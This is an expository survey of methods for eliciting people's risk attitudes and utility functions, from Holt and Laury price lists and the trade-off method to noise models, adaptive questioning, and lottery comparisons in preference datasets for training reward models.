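Many people struggle to say exactly where they become indifferent between two options. With a price list, they only have to choose one option in each row. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) uses a list of ten rows. In the first row, option A pays $2.00 with a 1 in 10 chance and $1.60 otherwise, while option B pays $3.85 with a 1 in 10 chance and $0.10 otherwise. The chance of the better prize rises by 10 percentage points with each row, for both options. A risk-neutral person chooses A, the safer option, in the first four rows and B in the rest.

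The switching row gives a range for the curvature of utility. Someone who takes A six times prefers it at a 60% chance of the better prize but not at 70%. Under power utility, she would be indifferent at 60% if her exponent were 0.59 and at 70% if it were 0.32, so her exponent lies between 0.32 and 0.59. Probability weighting distorts this estimate too. Someone with linear utility who weights probabilities according to Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters would take A five times, and the analyst would put her exponent between 0.59 and 0.85 when it is actually 1.

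The price list can also pair a fixed lottery with rising sure amounts, which brackets the person's certainty equivalent. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) analyses this version. Experimenters usually pay out one row, chosen at random after the person has completed the list, so that she has a reason to answer every row honestly. The list also reveals confusion, as when 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 participants switched back from B to A at least once in the first list.

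With free binary choices, the analyst presents one pair of lotteries at a time instead of a list. For example, he might ask a participant to choose between a 60% chance of 50 dollars and a 40% chance of 100 dollars, with nothing otherwise. If she takes the 60% chance, then with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, 0.6 × u(50) is at least 0.4, so u(50) is at least 0.67. Each answer gives only an inequality, so the analyst needs many of them. However, neither option has to be certain, and he can vary prizes and probabilities independently, which he must do to estimate curvature and probability weighting together.

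### The trade-off method

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) found a way to measure a person's utility without knowing how that person weights probabilities. In one of their questions, people imagine they have one of two diseases and must choose an operation before learning which. The common operation gives them 5 more years of life under disease 1 and 6 under disease 2. The new operation gives them 2 years under disease 1 and Y years under disease 2. They are asked what value of Y would make the two operations equally good.

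The average answer was 11.3, so a gain from 6 to 11.3 years under disease 2 makes up for losing three years under disease 1. The next question replaced the 6 with the person's own answer, and the average answer was 17.0. Since the gain from 11.3 to 17.0 years makes up for the same loss, it must be worth as much as the gain from 6 to 11.3. Two more rounds gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years has a utility of 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

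To see why the weights cancel, call the starting outcome x₀, the answers x₁, x₂ and so on, and the two fixed reference outcomes r and R, here 2 and 5 years. Let s be the weight the person gives to disease 2, whatever its probability. Indifference in the first question means

s·u(x₁) + (1 − s)·u(r) = s·u(x₀) + (1 − s)·u(R)

which rearranges to

s·[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − s)·[u(R) − u(r)]

The second question gives, in the same way,

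s·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − s)·[u(R) − u(r)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing both by s leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

The weight must be above zero and the same in every question, but the analyst does not need to know it. In cumulative prospect theory, the weight on an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome. The reference outcomes must therefore lie entirely below or entirely above the x values, and the x values must be all gains or all losses. The probability can even be unknown. Wakker and Deneffe gave their participants only a vague idea of how common each disease was, and they note that a word such as "probably" would be enough, as long as the person interprets it the same way each time.

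They then asked 20 of the same people standard gambles about the same outcomes:

| Years of life (average) | Utility from the trade-off method | Utility from the standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The standard gamble made people look far more cautious. Certainty equivalents fell in between, at 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years for utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Wakker and Deneffe attribute both gaps partly to the special attraction of certainty. But probability weighting can't fully explain the standard-gamble result. Under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, an outcome with a utility of 0.25 should match a chance of about 19%, but people asked for 54%. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that someone who must answer with a probability pays more attention to the probabilities, and so dislikes the gamble more.

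The trade-off method has its own drawbacks. Both options are uncertain, and participants found the questions harder at first. Sixteen of 81 participants seem to have taken a short cut by adding the same amount each time. Because each answer goes into the next question, errors build up, and the ninth value has about three times the error of the first. The analyst also can't choose where the sequence ends, and for four people, no length of life was long enough to complete the last step. If the questions are for real prizes, a person who sees how they work can gain by overstating her answers, because they return as prizes in later questions.

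An easier remedy is to ask for certainty equivalents of lotteries with a one-third chance of the better prize, since people on average give that chance a weight close to one third. This removes the distortion for the average person but not for each individual, which is a serious drawback if the system is to act for one person.

### Real and hypothetical stakes

Holt and Laury also tested whether people choose differently when the prizes are real. When they paid in cash, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 at the basic stakes to 6.0 at 20 times those stakes and 7.2 at 90 times, where the largest prize was $346.50. With hypothetical prizes, the average stayed around 5 at every scale. Critics objected that everyone had faced the small stakes first, so Holt and Laury gave each of 168 students a single list in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* (2005).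 Multiplying the stakes by 20 raised the average from 5.7 to 6.7 safe choices when the money was real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when it was hypothetical.

Hypothetical questions thus seem good enough for small stakes but are likely to understate people's caution about large ones. The cash results are also evidence against power utility, which predicts the same number of safe choices at every scale. A system that asks about missed flights or broken crockery can rarely carry out the lotteries it describes. It can still check people's answers against small lotteries that it does carry out, and act more cautiously than the answers suggest when the stakes are high.

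### How far answers from different formats agree

In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people in Basel and Berlin six tasks in one day, with money at stake in each. Three tasks used lotteries with stated probabilities: a version of Holt and Laury's list, a set of other price lists, and pairs of lotteries that a computer adjusted to earlier answers. In the other three, people inflated a virtual balloon that might burst, turned over cards until they chose to stop or hit a losing card, and bet on grids of black and white dots.

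Everyone came out as risk averse in the balloon task, but only 21% did in the card task. Across the six tasks, 88% of people changed category at least once. People's ranking by caution was also only weakly consistent between tasks, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.34 and a median of 0.11. Pedroni and colleagues also fitted cumulative prospect theory to three of the tasks, to check whether people's underlying parameters were stable even if their choices varied. The parameters agreed even less, with correlations of at most 0.12, and the typical person appeared loss averse in the two lottery tasks and the opposite in the card task.

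The six tasks differ far more than the question formats in this section do, and Pedroni and colleagues accept that more similar methods would probably agree better. The correlations among the three lottery tasks were 0.21 to 0.34, which is higher than the overall figure but still low. Allowing for measurement error and for people's skill with numbers changed little. Pedroni and colleagues conclude that people may partly construct their preferences while answering, using a strategy that depends on the task. They don't conclude that nobody has a stable risk preference, because every correlation was positive and people's own descriptions of their risk-taking agree much better across questionnaires.

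Some formats give steadier results than others. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, gave 97 students in Bari two tasks each. One was a price list with 10 or 20 rows. The other was an ordered lottery selection, in which a person picks her favourite from five or six even-chance gambles, ranging from a sure 16 points, through 12 or 24, to nothing or 48. The students did each task before and after 24 rounds of unpaid practice with dice. The correlation between a student's earlier and later choices was 0.69 and 0.73 for the two price lists, but only 0.34 and 0.37 for the two ordered selections. A score built from 10 or 20 choices should be steadier than a single pick. Caferra and colleagues nonetheless conclude that behaviour changed more under price lists, which is hard to reconcile with these correlations.

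The price lists had a different weakness, in that they could make a confused person look risk averse. Students who made more mistakes recording the practice rounds made more safe choices on the lists, but not in the ordered selections. A system that took a confused person's answers literally would be too cautious on her behalf.

The safest course is to use questions that resemble the choices the system will make. If it will often weigh a sure option against a risky one, the questions should include sure options, because people's attraction to certainty is part of the behaviour it has to predict. If it needs utilities that apply to many kinds of lottery, pairs of uncertain options or the trade-off method are better. In either case, a few questions in a second format will show how much the estimate depends on the format.

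### Outcomes that are not money

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) suggests that an AI agent could show its user a price list about travel, to find the point at which she will risk a delay or a missed flight for a chance of a shorter journey. Travel times can vary smoothly, but written answers and robot behaviours usually can't. Certainty equivalents and the trade-off method are then ruled out, because both require the analyst to adjust an outcome until the person is indifferent. The standard gamble and free choices require only the probabilities to vary.

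For written answers to a medical question, the best outcome might be a complete and correct answer, the worst a confident answer with the wrong dose, and the middle one a reply that sends the reader to a pharmacist. In a standard gamble, the person gives the lowest probability of a correct answer at which she would risk the wrong dose rather than take the referral. She should read all three texts first, because "a wrong answer" could mean anything from a typing error to an overdose.

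Lottery questions are hard to answer when the worst outcome is far worse than the others. Suppose a robot fetches drinks, and the analyst makes an injury the worst outcome. For a lottery between fast delivery and injury to be as good as slow delivery or a broken cup, the chance of fast delivery must be so close to 100% that nobody can tell the two answers apart. It is better to work in stages. If slow delivery is as good as an 80% chance of fast delivery and otherwise a broken cup, its utility is 0.8 on a scale that runs from the broken cup to fast delivery. The analyst then asks what chance of fast delivery, with injury otherwise, is as good as the broken cup. If the answer is 99%, slow delivery has a utility of 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.998 on the full scale. The 99% is still hard to judge, but an error in it doesn't change where slow delivery falls between the broken cup and fast delivery.

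Probabilities are easier to grasp when people can see them. Holt and Laury explained their probabilities as throws of a ten-sided die. Pedroni and colleagues used numbers with pie charts in one task and a grid of 100 black and white dots in another. They scattered the dots when they wanted the odds to be ambiguous, so an analyst measuring only attitudes to risk should keep the colours in separate blocks.

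A questionnaire also needs questions that reveal whether the person is following it:

- A dominated option, which is worse whatever her attitude to risk. The last row of Holt and Laury's list is one, a sure $2.00 against a sure $3.85. With written answers, it could be a 70% chance of the good answer against a 90% chance, with the same bad answer otherwise.
- Repeats of earlier pairs, some with left and right swapped. Pedroni and colleagues asked each of their 25 starting pairs twice, and again if the two answers differed.
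- A few comprehension questions before the start, such as which of two lotteries gives the better chance of the good outcome.

Someone who often picks dominated options has probably misunderstood the task, and the analyst should explain it again or set that person's answers aside. But the analyst should keep inconsistent answers to repeated questions, because they show how noisy the respondent's choices are.

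### Choosing each question from the answers so far

A fixed questionnaire wastes questions. Once the traveller has refused a ticket with a 75% chance of a seat, the program gains nothing by offering her one with a 50% chance. If it always offers the ticket in the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves the range, and seven error-free answers narrow the range for flight B to less than one percentage point.

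With several unknown utilities, the possible values form a region instead of a range. Suppose an analyst wants to find a person's utilities for 30 and 60 dollars, with the utility of 0 dollars set to 0 and that of 100 dollars set to 1. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the increases in utility from 0 to 30 dollars, from 30 to 60 and from 60 to 100. None of them is negative and they sum to 1, so the possible pairs (v₁, v₂) form a triangle. The analyst first asks her to choose between 30 dollars for sure and a 30% chance of 100 dollars. If she takes the sure amount, v₁ is at least 0.3, and 49% of the triangle remains. The analyst then offers 60 dollars for sure or an 80% chance of 100 dollars, which compares v₁ + v₂ with 0.8. Either answer removes about half of the remaining region, so the two choices reduce it to about a quarter of its original size.

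Expected utility is a weighted sum of the steps, so every answer cuts the triangle along a straight line. With more outcomes, the triangle becomes a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, which gives the polyhedral method its name. Market researchers developed the method in the early 2000s to learn which product features customers value. In their version, the researcher draws an ellipsoid around the remaining region and looks for a question that cuts across the ellipsoid's longest axis. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions*, point out that successive cuts can end up nearly parallel, and that nobody had proved that the region must shrink to a single point.

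Their method plans the cuts before it looks for the questions. It finds the smallest ball that contains the region and makes a round of cuts through the ball's centre, all at right angles to one another, with one cut for each unknown. For every cut it then constructs a pair of lotteries that the person will rank one way on one side of the cut and the other way on the other side. With d unknowns, where d is at least 2, each round of d questions multiplies the radius of the ball by at most

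√(1 − 1/d)

Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the radius takes 14 questions with two unknown utilities and 360 with nine. Typical performance should be better than this worst case, but the guarantee is still a good reason to keep the number of unknowns small. More unknowns also make the questions harder. To make every possible cut, the method may need lotteries with two more outcomes than there are unknowns. With nine unknowns, that means comparing two lotteries with eleven outcomes each, which few people can do.

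The bigger problem is that Wei and colleagues assume error-free answers. One wrong answer permanently removes the person's true utility function from the region, so every later question searches the wrong part. They also assume that people maximize expected utility. Two other 2026 papers each relax one of these assumptions. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* allows for mistakes, and *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* uses cumulative prospect theory instead of expected utility.

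Bayesian methods allow for mistakes by making utility functions that conflict with an answer less probable instead of ruling them out. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (2013) uses the updated probabilities after each answer to choose the next question. Suppose the utility of flight B is equally likely to be above or below 0.75, and the traveller answers in line with her preferences 90% of the time. When she refuses a 75% ticket, the probability that B's utility is above 0.75 rises to 90%. If she later accepts the same ticket, the probability returns to 50%, so the program has wasted two questions but hasn't ruled out the correct value.

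The same approach can test which theory describes a person. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) selects from about 16,000 pairs of lotteries those that best distinguish between six theories of risky choice, including expected utility and cumulative prospect theory. Such a test is useful early on because a method that assumes expected utility will keep narrowing the region even for someone who weights probabilities nonlinearly, and will produce a precise but wrong answer.

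Adaptive questions also give people a motive to mislead. If refusing a ticket makes the next offer better, a shrewd person will refuse tickets she likes. Pedroni and colleagues dealt with this by mixing the adjusted pairs in random order and not telling participants about the adjustment. A program that serves the same user for years can't rely on hiding the adjustment from her, but it can tell her that false answers will lead it to book tickets she doesn't want.

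Wei and colleagues stop asking questions when the region is small enough. A program that has to make a decision can often stop earlier, once the same option is best under every utility function that is still plausible.

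## Fitting a utility function to noisy lottery choices

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice give the same answer only about 75–85% of the time. Often no utility function fits every answer, so the analyst looks for the one that makes the answers most probable.

### A fit by hand

Suppose a person chooses four times between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. She takes the sure amount when it is 30 or 50 dollars, but takes the gamble when it is 20 or 40. At least one answer must be a mistake, since anyone who prefers 30 dollars to the gamble should also prefer 40.

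Let her utility be u(x) = (x/100)ᵃ, so that nothing has a utility of 0 and 100 dollars a utility of 1. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5. With logistic noise, the probability that she takes a sure amount x is

P(sure x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(x/100)ᵃ − 0.5]))

The likelihood of a pair of values for a and β is the probability of all her answers together, which is the product of the separate probabilities if her errors are independent. For K choices between lotteries Aₖ and Bₖ, with zₖ equal to 1 if she chose Aₖ and −1 if she chose Bₖ, its logarithm is

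log L(a, β) = −Σₖ log(1 + exp(−β zₖ [EU(Aₖ) − EU(Bₖ)]))

With β fixed at 10, three values of a give her answers these probabilities:

| Sure amount | Her choice | a = 1 | a = 0.65 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | gamble | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 30 | sure | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 40 | gamble | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 50 | sure | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood | | 0.042 | 0.096 | 0.039 |

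The best exponent is about 0.65, which makes the gamble worth 34 dollars. Letting β vary as well hardly changes the answer, because the best β is just under 10.

Four answers are weak evidence, though. If she is risk neutral but noisier, with a = 1 and β = 3, the likelihood is 0.072, and tossing a coin for every answer would give 0.063. The data barely distinguish a fairly careful risk-averse person from a careless risk-neutral one. If she gave the same pattern of answers ten times, the risk-averse explanation would be about 17 times as likely as the risk-neutral one, up from 1.3 times.

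### When noise passes for risk attitude

More answers don't help if the noise model itself is wrong. Economists usually write power utility with a coefficient of risk aversion, ω, in place of the exponent:

u(x) = x^(1−ω) / (1 − ω), or log x when ω = 1

A person with ω = 0 is risk neutral, and a larger ω means more risk aversion. The standard model, a random utility model, adds noise to each lottery's expected utility. Analysts who compare people often assume the noise is the same size for everyone.

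*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) showed that the standard model can predict that a more risk-averse person will choose the riskier option more often. An example in the 2015 version of the paper offers a choice between 5 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with a 10% chance and 1 dollar otherwise. Anyone with ω above 0.19 prefers the sure 5 dollars. With β = 1, the predicted probability of taking the gamble falls from 87% at ω = 0 to 22% at ω = 0.75, then rises to 33% at ω = 2 and 44% at ω = 5.

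This happens because a large ω flattens the utility curve over every amount above a dollar. The expected utilities of the two options differ by 1.27 at ω = 0.75 but by 0.70 at ω = 2, so noise of a fixed size reverses the preference more often at ω = 2. An analyst who sees someone take the gamble a third of the time can't tell whether that person's ω is 0.32 or 2. The turning point also depends on the unit of money. If the analyst enters the same prizes in cents and keeps β at 1, it moves from ω = 0.75 to about a third.

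Apesteguia and Ballester prove that a turning point exists for every pair of lotteries where only less risk-averse people prefer the riskier lottery. Their proof covers the two common utility families, power and exponential, and isn't limited to logistic noise. They also show that switching from expected utility to theories with probability weighting usually doesn't remove the problem.

A re-analysis of 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults shows how much this matters in practice. The standard model estimated the population's ω at 0.66, while a model without the flaw estimated it at 0.75. The standard model understated risk aversion most among the most risk-averse fifth of the sample, for whom it estimated ω at 1.46 and the other model estimated it at 1.87.

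### Repairing the noise model

Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is to put the noise in the risk attitude instead of the utilities. In this random-preference model, a person's ω varies a little from one choice to the next, and each time she picks the option that is better for her current value. If ω* is the value at which the two options are equally good, and the variation is logistic, then

P(riskier option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ω* − ω)))

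This probability always falls as ω rises. With the Danish estimate of β, about 2.5, a person takes the 60-dollar gamble 20% of the time if her average ω is 0.75 and 1% of the time if it is 2.

A person in this model never takes an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, but real people sometimes do. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a small probability of picking the wrong option by accident (a lapse), which they estimate at 5% for the Danish sample. The lapse probability needs an upper limit. Three of the Danish participants always chose the safer lottery, even when it was certain to pay less. If the lapse probability can be as high as 100%, the best fit for these people is an extreme love of risk combined with always picking the option they don't want.

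The other remedy is to keep the noise on the options but measure them on a scale that doesn't shrink as risk aversion grows. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, compare three such scales:

- Certainty equivalents. In the 60-dollar example, the gamble is worth 1.93 dollars at ω = 0.75 and 1.11 at ω = 2, so the gap to the sure 5 dollars widens as it should. But the method can fail when both options are risky. With power utility, it fails for 36 of the 40 Danish pairs.
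- Contextual utility, which Nathaniel Wilcox proposed. The analyst divides the difference in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst prizes in the pair. The hand fit did this implicitly, because every question had 0 and 100 dollars as its worst and best prizes. It works for many pairs but not all.
- Compensating premiums. The premium is the amount one would have to add to every prize in the worse lottery to make it as good as the better one. Keffert and Schweizer prove that this scale gives the right direction whenever the premium itself grows with risk aversion, as it does for the rows of Holt and Laury's price list.

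Keffert and Schweizer also argue that Apesteguia and Ballester ask for too much. Suppose one lottery pays 4, 9 or 12 with equal probability, and another pays 4 with probability one third and 10 otherwise. Someone who cares almost only about the worst prize will be nearly indifferent, since it is 4 in both. A moderately cautious person has a stronger preference for the second lottery, so she may well choose it more reliably. A random-preference model can't represent this because it doesn't account for how much better one option is. The sensible response is to leave such pairs out of the questionnaire.

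Their reanalysis of the Danish data suggests that most of the problem comes from assuming equal noise. When they gave everyone the same noise, the standard model squeezed all the estimates of ω into the range from −1 to 1. Giving each person a separate noise level moved the estimate by more than 0.2 for 164 of the 253 people, and the results then largely agreed with those of the other models. None of the five models they tried clearly fitted best. A program that learns from one user can therefore use the standard model if it estimates that user's β and has enough varied questions. A program that pools many users should estimate a separate β for each or use one of the other models.

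### Curvature and probability weighting

Even a good noise model doesn't explain why a person dislikes a gamble. Suppose someone is indifferent between 42 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. If she weights probabilities like the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study, she gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, and linear utility fits her choice exactly. If she doesn't weight probabilities and her utility function is xᵃ, then 0.42ᵃ = 0.5, so a = 0.80.

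Raising the prize doesn't help. For an even chance of 1,000 dollars, both explanations predict 420. Changing the probability does:

| Chance of 100 dollars | Linear utility with weighting | Exponent of 0.80, no weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 6 |
| 50% | 42 | 42 |
| 90% | 71 | 88 |

With noisy answers, one question isn't enough. Suppose the analyst offers a choice between 12 dollars for sure and a 10% chance of 100 dollars, and β is 10 on a scale where 100 dollars has a value of 1. She takes the gamble 66% of the time under the first explanation and 30% under the second. If the first explanation is true, it takes about eleven such answers, on average, to make it 20 times as likely as the second. The analyst can avoid the tedium of repeating one question by using other small probabilities, which also help distinguish the two explanations.

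The two explanations can also both be partly true, so it is better to estimate the exponent and the weighting parameter together. For a chance p of 100 dollars, the certainty equivalent c then satisfies

(c/100)ᵃ = w(p)

The median answers of Tversky and Kahneman's students (36 dollars for an even chance, 14 for a 5% chance) give an exponent of about 0.96 and a weighting parameter of about 0.53. Without weighting, the exponent would be 0.68, so probability weighting accounts for nearly all the apparent curvature. But two parameters will fit almost any two answers, so testing the model requires an answer at a third probability.

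### Fitting a curve of any shape

Power utility is itself a guess. If the true curve bends sharply at some amount, such as next month's rent, no exponent will show it. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) avoids choosing a formula. It makes these assumptions instead:

- One person makes all the choices and maximises expected utility, apart from errors.
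- Her utility rises with money, never gets steeper, and has a slope below some known limit. The analyst sets it to 0 at nothing and 1 at the largest prize.
- The errors are independent, have the same spread in every question, and follow the distribution that leads to the logistic choice rule. Their size is unknown, but the analyst sets an upper limit on β.

The estimator chooses the curve and the β that make the answers most probable. The curve affects the likelihood only through the utilities it assigns to prizes that appear in the questions, so the analyst needs to estimate only those utilities. Joining these points with straight lines doesn't worsen the fit.

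The remaining difficulty is that utility and β multiply each other, so the 2026 method estimates the product βu(y) for each prize y. The largest prize has a utility of 1, so its product is β, and dividing the other products by β gives the remaining utilities. The log-likelihood is concave in these products and the shape restrictions are linear, so standard software can find the best fit without getting stuck on a lower peak. That isn't true of every noise model. When Keffert and Schweizer put the noise on certainty equivalents, one participant's likelihood had a peak near ω = 1 and a higher one at ω = 3.23.

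Two kinds of data push β to an extreme. If no permitted curve gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the best fit is β = 0, which means pure guessing. If some curve explains every answer, β rises to whatever upper limit the analyst set. A short questionnaire can easily produce this second result by chance, and the estimate then reflects that limit rather than the person.

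The main guarantee concerns the products βu. With N prizes, counting zero and the maximum, and K questions, their error shrinks at least as fast as

√(N/K)

so four times as many questions halve the bound. The questions must differ enough to provide N − 1 independent pieces of information, because repeating the same few comparisons may never reveal the rest of the curve. Between the prizes, the straight lines add an error of order 1/N if the prizes are evenly spread. The analyst therefore needs more prizes to trace the curve, and must add questions faster than prizes.

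The paper proposes asking questions in rounds. Each round starts with one fewer question than there are prizes, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and ends with a question that introduces a new prize. With 5 prizes at the start, ten rounds would use 14 prizes by the last round and take 95 questions, which is a lot for one person to answer.

The guarantee establishes that the error eventually vanishes, and how quickly. But we can't use it to tell whether 95 questions are enough, because it contains a constant that grows exponentially with the limit on β and is roughly a billion for a limit of 10.

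The paper tests its method on a simulated decision-maker and a portfolio problem. The tests show that adding correct information about the curve's shape makes the estimation more efficient, and support the paper's result that portfolios chosen with the estimated utility tolerate both response errors and estimation errors. The simulated decision-maker satisfies the method's assumptions, but a real person who values a 10% chance of 100 dollars at 19 dollars does not, because a curve that only flattens cannot value it above 10 dollars. The method would have to treat her consistent preference for long shots as repeated errors, and would tend to underestimate β. The analyst can drop the requirement that the curve flattens and still use the same kind of software, but the method would then attribute her preference to a steepening curve instead of probability weighting.

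### Recovering a whole population's attitudes

Sometimes the analyst has answers from many people but only one or two from each. That is too few to fit any one person's utility function, but all the answers together may be enough to learn how risk attitudes are distributed across the population.

In general, choice frequencies do not determine the distribution of preferences. Suppose half the population ranks four options A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. If the halves swap the order of their last two options, the rankings become A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, but the share of people choosing each option stays the same for every possible menu.

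Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility, at most one distribution of utility functions can produce a given set of choice frequencies. Lin (2026) gives a short proof for money prizes in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*. Suppose the prizes are 0, 50 and 100 dollars, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. Someone prefers a sure 50 dollars to a 60% chance of 100 if their u(50) is above 0.6. If 70% of people prefer the sure 50 dollars, and 40% still prefer it to an 80% chance of 100, then 30% have a u(50) between 0.6 and 0.8. Varying the chance of winning 100 dollars gives the whole distribution of u(50).

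With prizes of 0, 30, 60 and 100 dollars, each person has two unknown utilities, u(30) and u(60). Choices between suitable pairs of lotteries reveal the distribution of any weighted sum of the two, such as their average. The distributions of all these sums determine the joint distribution, by the Cramér–Wold theorem. So the analyst can learn whether people with a high u(30) also tend to have a high u(60), even if nobody answers more than one question.

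The theorem assumes that all the variation in answers comes from differences in utility. Suppose everyone has a u(50) of 0.7 but picks the wrong option 10% of the time. Then 10% of people will take $50 over a 95% chance of $100, and the analyst will conclude that a tenth of the population is extremely risk averse. If some people take a lottery that is plainly worse, as some of the Danish participants did, no distribution of increasing utility functions fits the data.

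Lin asks whether the theorem survives when people depart from expected utility in the way Allais described. The answer depends on how they depart from it:

| Theory that everyone follows | Do choice frequencies determine the distribution? |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | Yes |
| Weighted utility | Yes with three prizes, no with four or more |
| Betweenness preferences in general | No, even with three prizes |

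Disappointment aversion, which Gul proposed in 1991, adds one parameter, d, to expected utility. A positive d gives less weight to prizes that are better than the lottery's value. With linear utility, a chance p of winning 100 dollars is worth 100p / (1 + d(1 − p)) dollars. If d is 0.38, an even chance is worth 42 dollars and a 10% chance is worth about 7 dollars, so disappointment aversion is a third explanation of the 42-dollar answer. Lin proves that choice frequencies determine the joint distribution of d and the utilities.

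Weighted utility instead attaches a positive weight to each prize and multiplies the prize's probability by it before averaging. With four prizes, Lin constructs two populations that both follow this theory and have different attitudes, but choose with the same frequencies from every menu. The construction makes a small change to a smooth distribution, so it proves that ambiguity exists without showing how large it can be. Betweenness preferences, which include both theories, require only that a mixture of two lotteries never be better than both or worse than both. The trick of swapping the lower parts of two rankings works again for these preferences. Lin's results do not cover cumulative prospect theory.

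In the betweenness example, an analyst cannot tell the two populations apart with any single question, but could with a pair of questions. Nobody in one population chooses both p over q and p′ over q′, while half the people in the other do. To detect this difference, the analyst must ask everyone both questions and record each person's pair of answers, because the totals for each question are the same in both populations.

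## Adding lottery comparisons to preference datasets

The lottery questions so far involved only a few outcomes, so an analyst could estimate a utility for each one. A preference dataset may cover thousands of outcomes, such as chatbot replies or robot movements. Developers use it to train a reward model that can also score outcomes nobody has judged. A typical record contains a situation, two options and the person's choice. Each option is a single outcome, so developers who also want to learn people's attitudes to risk need records in which the options are lotteries.

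### What a risky record contains

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling down a corridor and two people are walking towards it. A risky record lists the possible outcomes of each option with their probabilities:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation | Corridor, two people approaching |
| Option A: keep going | 95%: arrives in 20 seconds; 5%: bumps into someone and arrives in 30 seconds |
| Option B: slow down | 100%: arrives in 40 seconds |
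| Choice | B |
| Person | Evaluator 17 |
| Display | Probabilities as a grid of dots, option A on the left |

This format can represent a sure outcome as a lottery with one entry at 100%, so developers can add risky records to an existing dataset without changing the old ones. Each record should identify the person who answered, because people differ in both risk attitude and choice noise, and because some differences between populations appear only in pairs of answers from the same person, as in Lin's betweenness example.

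The evaluator has to see the whole list of possible outcomes for each option. Many robotics datasets show only one recording per option. If continuing causes a bump 5% of the time, 95% of the recordings of that option show a robot that arrives sooner. An evaluator who prefers one of those recordings has compared two known outcomes, even though chance produced them. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warn that the way questions are structured may leave preference data with no information about risk.

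### Scoring a lottery

The Bradley–Terry model needs a score for each option. For a sure outcome o, the score is its reward, r(o). For a lottery we use a value V that combines the rewards of its outcomes, and the simplest choice is the expected reward. If r can assign any number to any outcome, this is expected utility, and r already includes the person's attitude to risk. In robotics, however, r is often a weighted sum of measured features φ, such as travel time and number of collisions:

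r(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + … + θ_dφ_d(o)

This is much more restrictive because only the average of each feature affects V, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A 5% chance of a 20-second delay then counts the same as a certain one-second delay, whatever the weights.

Prospect theory replaces the expected reward with

V(A) = π₁v(r(o₁) − r₀) + π₂v(r(o₂) − r₀) + … + πₙv(r(oₙ) − r₀)

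where r₀ is the reference point, and v and π are the value function and decision weights of cumulative prospect theory. They bring in five risk parameters: the exponents α for gains and η for losses, the loss aversion λ, and γ and δ for probability weighting.

Training adjusts the reward weights θ and the five risk parameters together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, the same objective used to fit a single utility function.

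The developer should fix the size of θ, for example by setting its length to 1, because the choices cannot determine it. If r₀ is zero, doubling every reward weight multiplies the value of gains by 2^α and of losses by 2^η. A smaller β, which means noisier choices, can cancel the change in gains, and adjusting λ can cancel any change that remains in losses. The estimate of loss aversion, λ, therefore depends on the unit of reward whenever α and η differ.

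A flexible reward model, such as a neural network, raises a harder problem. If r can be any function of the outcome, it can include the curvature of v and fit the choices equally well. The data can then determine the combined value v(r(o)) of each outcome and the probability weighting, but not reward and curvature separately. This is enough for choosing between lotteries, but not for working out how much of a person's caution comes from the outcomes themselves.

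### Mixing sure and risky comparisons

When reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons between sure outcomes can help separate the weights θ from the risk parameters. Because v always rises with reward, a person who makes no errors picks the sure outcome with the higher reward, whatever her risk parameters. Comparisons that trade one feature against another, such as a faster trip against more room for pedestrians, can therefore determine the relative weights in θ. Lottery comparisons can then determine the risk parameters. This depends on the features contributing additively to reward, so that saving ten seconds matters as much on a short trip as on a long one.

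The parts of a mixed dataset have different uses:

| Comparison | What it helps determine |
|---|---|
| Sure outcomes, covering as many outcomes as possible | The order of outcomes, and the relative reward weights if features add up |
| A sure outcome against a lottery | How cautious the person is overall |
| Lotteries with the same outcomes but varied probabilities, including small ones | Probability weighting as distinct from curvature |
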